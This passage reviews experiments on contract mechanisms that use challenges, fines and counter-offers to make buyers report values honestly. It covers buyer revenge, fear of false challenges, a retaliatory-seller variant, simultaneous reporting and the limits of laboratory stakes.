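Fehr and colleagues also tried to repair the mechanism by adjusting its numbers. In one version they lowered every price by 20, so that an honest buyer gained 90 instead of 70 and had more to lose from a dispute. Small lies after high effort fell to 16%, and sellers challenged more of them. But 38% of buyers now overstated the value. They seem to have feared that sellers, who got only 50 from an honest sale, would challenge an honest report out of envy, but sellers challenged only one of 90 honest reports after high effort.

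Another version kept the lower prices and cut the fine from 250 to 80. Sellers now challenged every lie that buyers told after high effort. Yet when the good was worth 260, the most common report, made by 41% of buyers, was 100, the lowest possible. These buyers expected a challenge and planned to accept the counter-offer. Buying for 105 and paying the fine of 80 left them with 75 for certain, whereas with an honest report they would earn 90 if unchallenged and lose 80 if challenged.

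A separate test of attitudes to risk supports this reading. Before the game, participants could accept or reject a gamble with equal chances of winning 12 dollars or losing 10. There were 64 lies of 100 and 34 honest reports among those who rejected it, compared with 1 such lie and 12 honest reports among those who accepted it. Overall, buyers told the truth in about 35% of cases with the small fine, and after small lies they still refused 64% of counter-offers.

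These two versions were also unpopular, and only about a third of pairs kept the mechanism when they had the choice. The experimenters then removed the fear of false accusations by having the computer, which knew the true value, block challenges to honest reports. No real contract could do this, because the mechanism is needed only when courts don't know the value. Overstatements after high effort disappeared, but buyers still refused 87% of counter-offers after small lies, and 58% of pairs dropped the mechanism.

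### Giving the seller a grievance

A different repair, based on the model, uses the seller's resentment to get her to challenge lies. In this retaliatory-seller mechanism, the seller also reports the value, and she pays for any disagreement with the buyer's report before deciding whether to challenge it.

1. The buyer and the seller announce a value at the same time. If they agree, they trade at the price for that value.
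2. If they disagree, the seller pays a fine at once. She can then accept the buyer's figure or challenge it.
3. If she challenges, the buyer pays a fine and receives a counter-offer. If he accepts, she gets his fine as well as the price. If he refuses, there is no trade.

Suppose the fines, prices and counter-offers are those of the first experiment, and the buyer reports 240 for a good worth 260 while the seller reports 260. The seller has already paid 250, so a challenge that the buyer refuses now costs her only the price of 175, while it still costs him 335. She is therefore willing to challenge if she would pay at least 52 cents to take a dollar from him, down from $1.27. If he reports 200, the threshold is 40 cents. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues cite estimates from the 2014 data that people in this type of game would pay between 17 and 46 cents, so challenges become plausible for many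 lies but remain borderline for the smallest. The buyer's own threshold for revenge barely changes, from about 2 cents to 3.

The table compares the first ten rounds of each version. The last two columns cover only sales after high effort, and the last column includes lies of every size.

| Version | Sellers choosing high effort | Buyers reporting honestly | Counter-offers that lying buyers refused |
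|---|---|---|---|
| Original mechanism | 57% | 37% | 43 of 52 |
| Lower prices | 75% | 46% | 16 of 21 |
| Lower prices, fine of 80 | 79% | 29% | 12 of 87 |
| Original with intensive training | 78% | 66% | 33 of 68 |
| Retaliatory seller | 70% | 75% | 11 of 44 |
| Retaliatory seller with intensive training | 92% | 94% | 3 of 18 |

Without training, sellers in the new mechanism challenged 44 of the 47 understatements that buyers made after high effort, so the grievance had the intended effect. The model explains less well why buyers accepted most of the counter-offers, since they could still take revenge by rejecting them at very little cost. One reason may be that 28 of the 47 lies were larger than 60, and accepting is worth more to a buyer after a large lie. Buyers may also see a seller as less hostile when she presses her case after already paying a fine for contradicting them.

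The mechanism also causes a new kind of dispute. In about a third of the sales without training, the two reports differed even though the buyer had not understated the value. The seller paid a fine each time, and in about half of these cases she then challenged the buyer, which nearly always ended in a refusal. With training, such disputes fell to about one sale in twenty. The strong results in the last row therefore depend on players who understand the game very well.

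In theory, the new mechanism can also lead both parties to report the same false value again, because a seller who expects the buyer to say 240 may prefer to agree rather than pay the fine and dispute the report. Fehr and colleagues construct an example in which both report 240 for a good worth 260, although the original mechanism would have produced a truthful report with the same players. But the example requires a seller willing to pay more than 82 cents to take a dollar from the buyer, so the problem may rarely matter.

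A designer might prefer to remove the opportunity for revenge. Bierbrauer and Netzer studied rules under which neither party can change the other's payoff by departing from the truth, so a resentful player cannot retaliate. Fehr and colleagues work out what such rules allow a buyer and a seller when any money one pays must go to the other. The price can depend only on whether they trade. If only the buyer's value varies, the contract can give him an option to buy at a fixed price. If the seller's cost varies too, neither the price nor the decision to trade can depend on what they report. Such a contract cannot reward either party for an investment that benefits the other, which was the reason for using a mechanism.

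### Reporting at the same time

Chen and colleagues tested their simultaneous report mechanism, in which the buyer and the seller both announce the state and the buyer faces a test only if they disagree. It did well in getting people to tell the truth, both when the parties knew the state for certain and when their information was incomplete. It also led to more truth-telling and higher efficiency than a variety of other mechanisms from the literature. Participants were willing to use it when they had a choice, unlike most pairs in the experiments on the original challenge game.

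Under this mechanism, the buyer can still take revenge in the test at little cost to himself. The mechanism probably does better than the challenge game because the seller has no safe way to let a lie pass. In the challenge game, she hears the buyer's report first, and if it is a small lie she can accept a slightly lower price and avoid all risk. When both report at once, she has to guess whether he will lie, and she loses money if she reports "low" for a high-value good and he turns out to be honest.

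The retaliatory-seller mechanism has the same feature, since a seller who understates the value pays a fine if the buyer does not understate it too. An honest seller also accuses nobody, because she states what she knows before hearing the buyer's report, and he may find that easier to forgive than a deliberate challenge. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that varied only the order of the reports.

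### Strangers, small sums and limited fines

In theory a designer can make the fine as large as necessary, but an experimenter can only take what participants are willing to risk. In the experiments by Fehr and colleagues, participants started with 20 dollars, half of it for the questionnaire, and left if they lost it all, as two did. We can therefore learn little from results with a fine of 250 points about a fine that could ruin a company. Many buyers were already afraid of false challenges at these stakes, and a much larger fine could easily make them more afraid.

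The sums people gave up for revenge were also small. Participants in the 70/20 experiment earned an average of 51 Australian dollars for about an hour and a half, and a buyer who refused after the smallest lie in the other game lost 15 points. In a contract a million times larger, revenge would still cost the buyer 2 cents for every dollar of harm, but the total would be substantial and might be his shareholders' money. Nobody has tested whether buyers would still take revenge at such stakes.

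The experimenters kept matching people with new partners to prevent reputations from forming. Companies that sign long contracts usually expect to deal with each other again, which could make them more careful about starting a dispute or more determined to win one. There is little evidence on this, but Katok and colleagues mention an experiment by Clark and Sefton in which a mechanism of the Abreu–Matsushima type worked better when the same two people played it repeatedly.

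The participants also had no say in the rules and could not talk to each other. Maskin suggested to Aghion, Fehr and colleagues that parties who design their own contract would discuss how they intended to play it, and the researchers agreed that this might make buyers more confident about their partners. Such discussion might have less effect on a buyer who refuses a counter-offer out of anger, because his partner has usually understood him correctly.

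In one respect, the mechanisms were easier to enforce in the laboratory than they would be in a market. A computer collected the fines and ended the trade, so two players who had just lost 250 points each could not cancel the contract and share the money.
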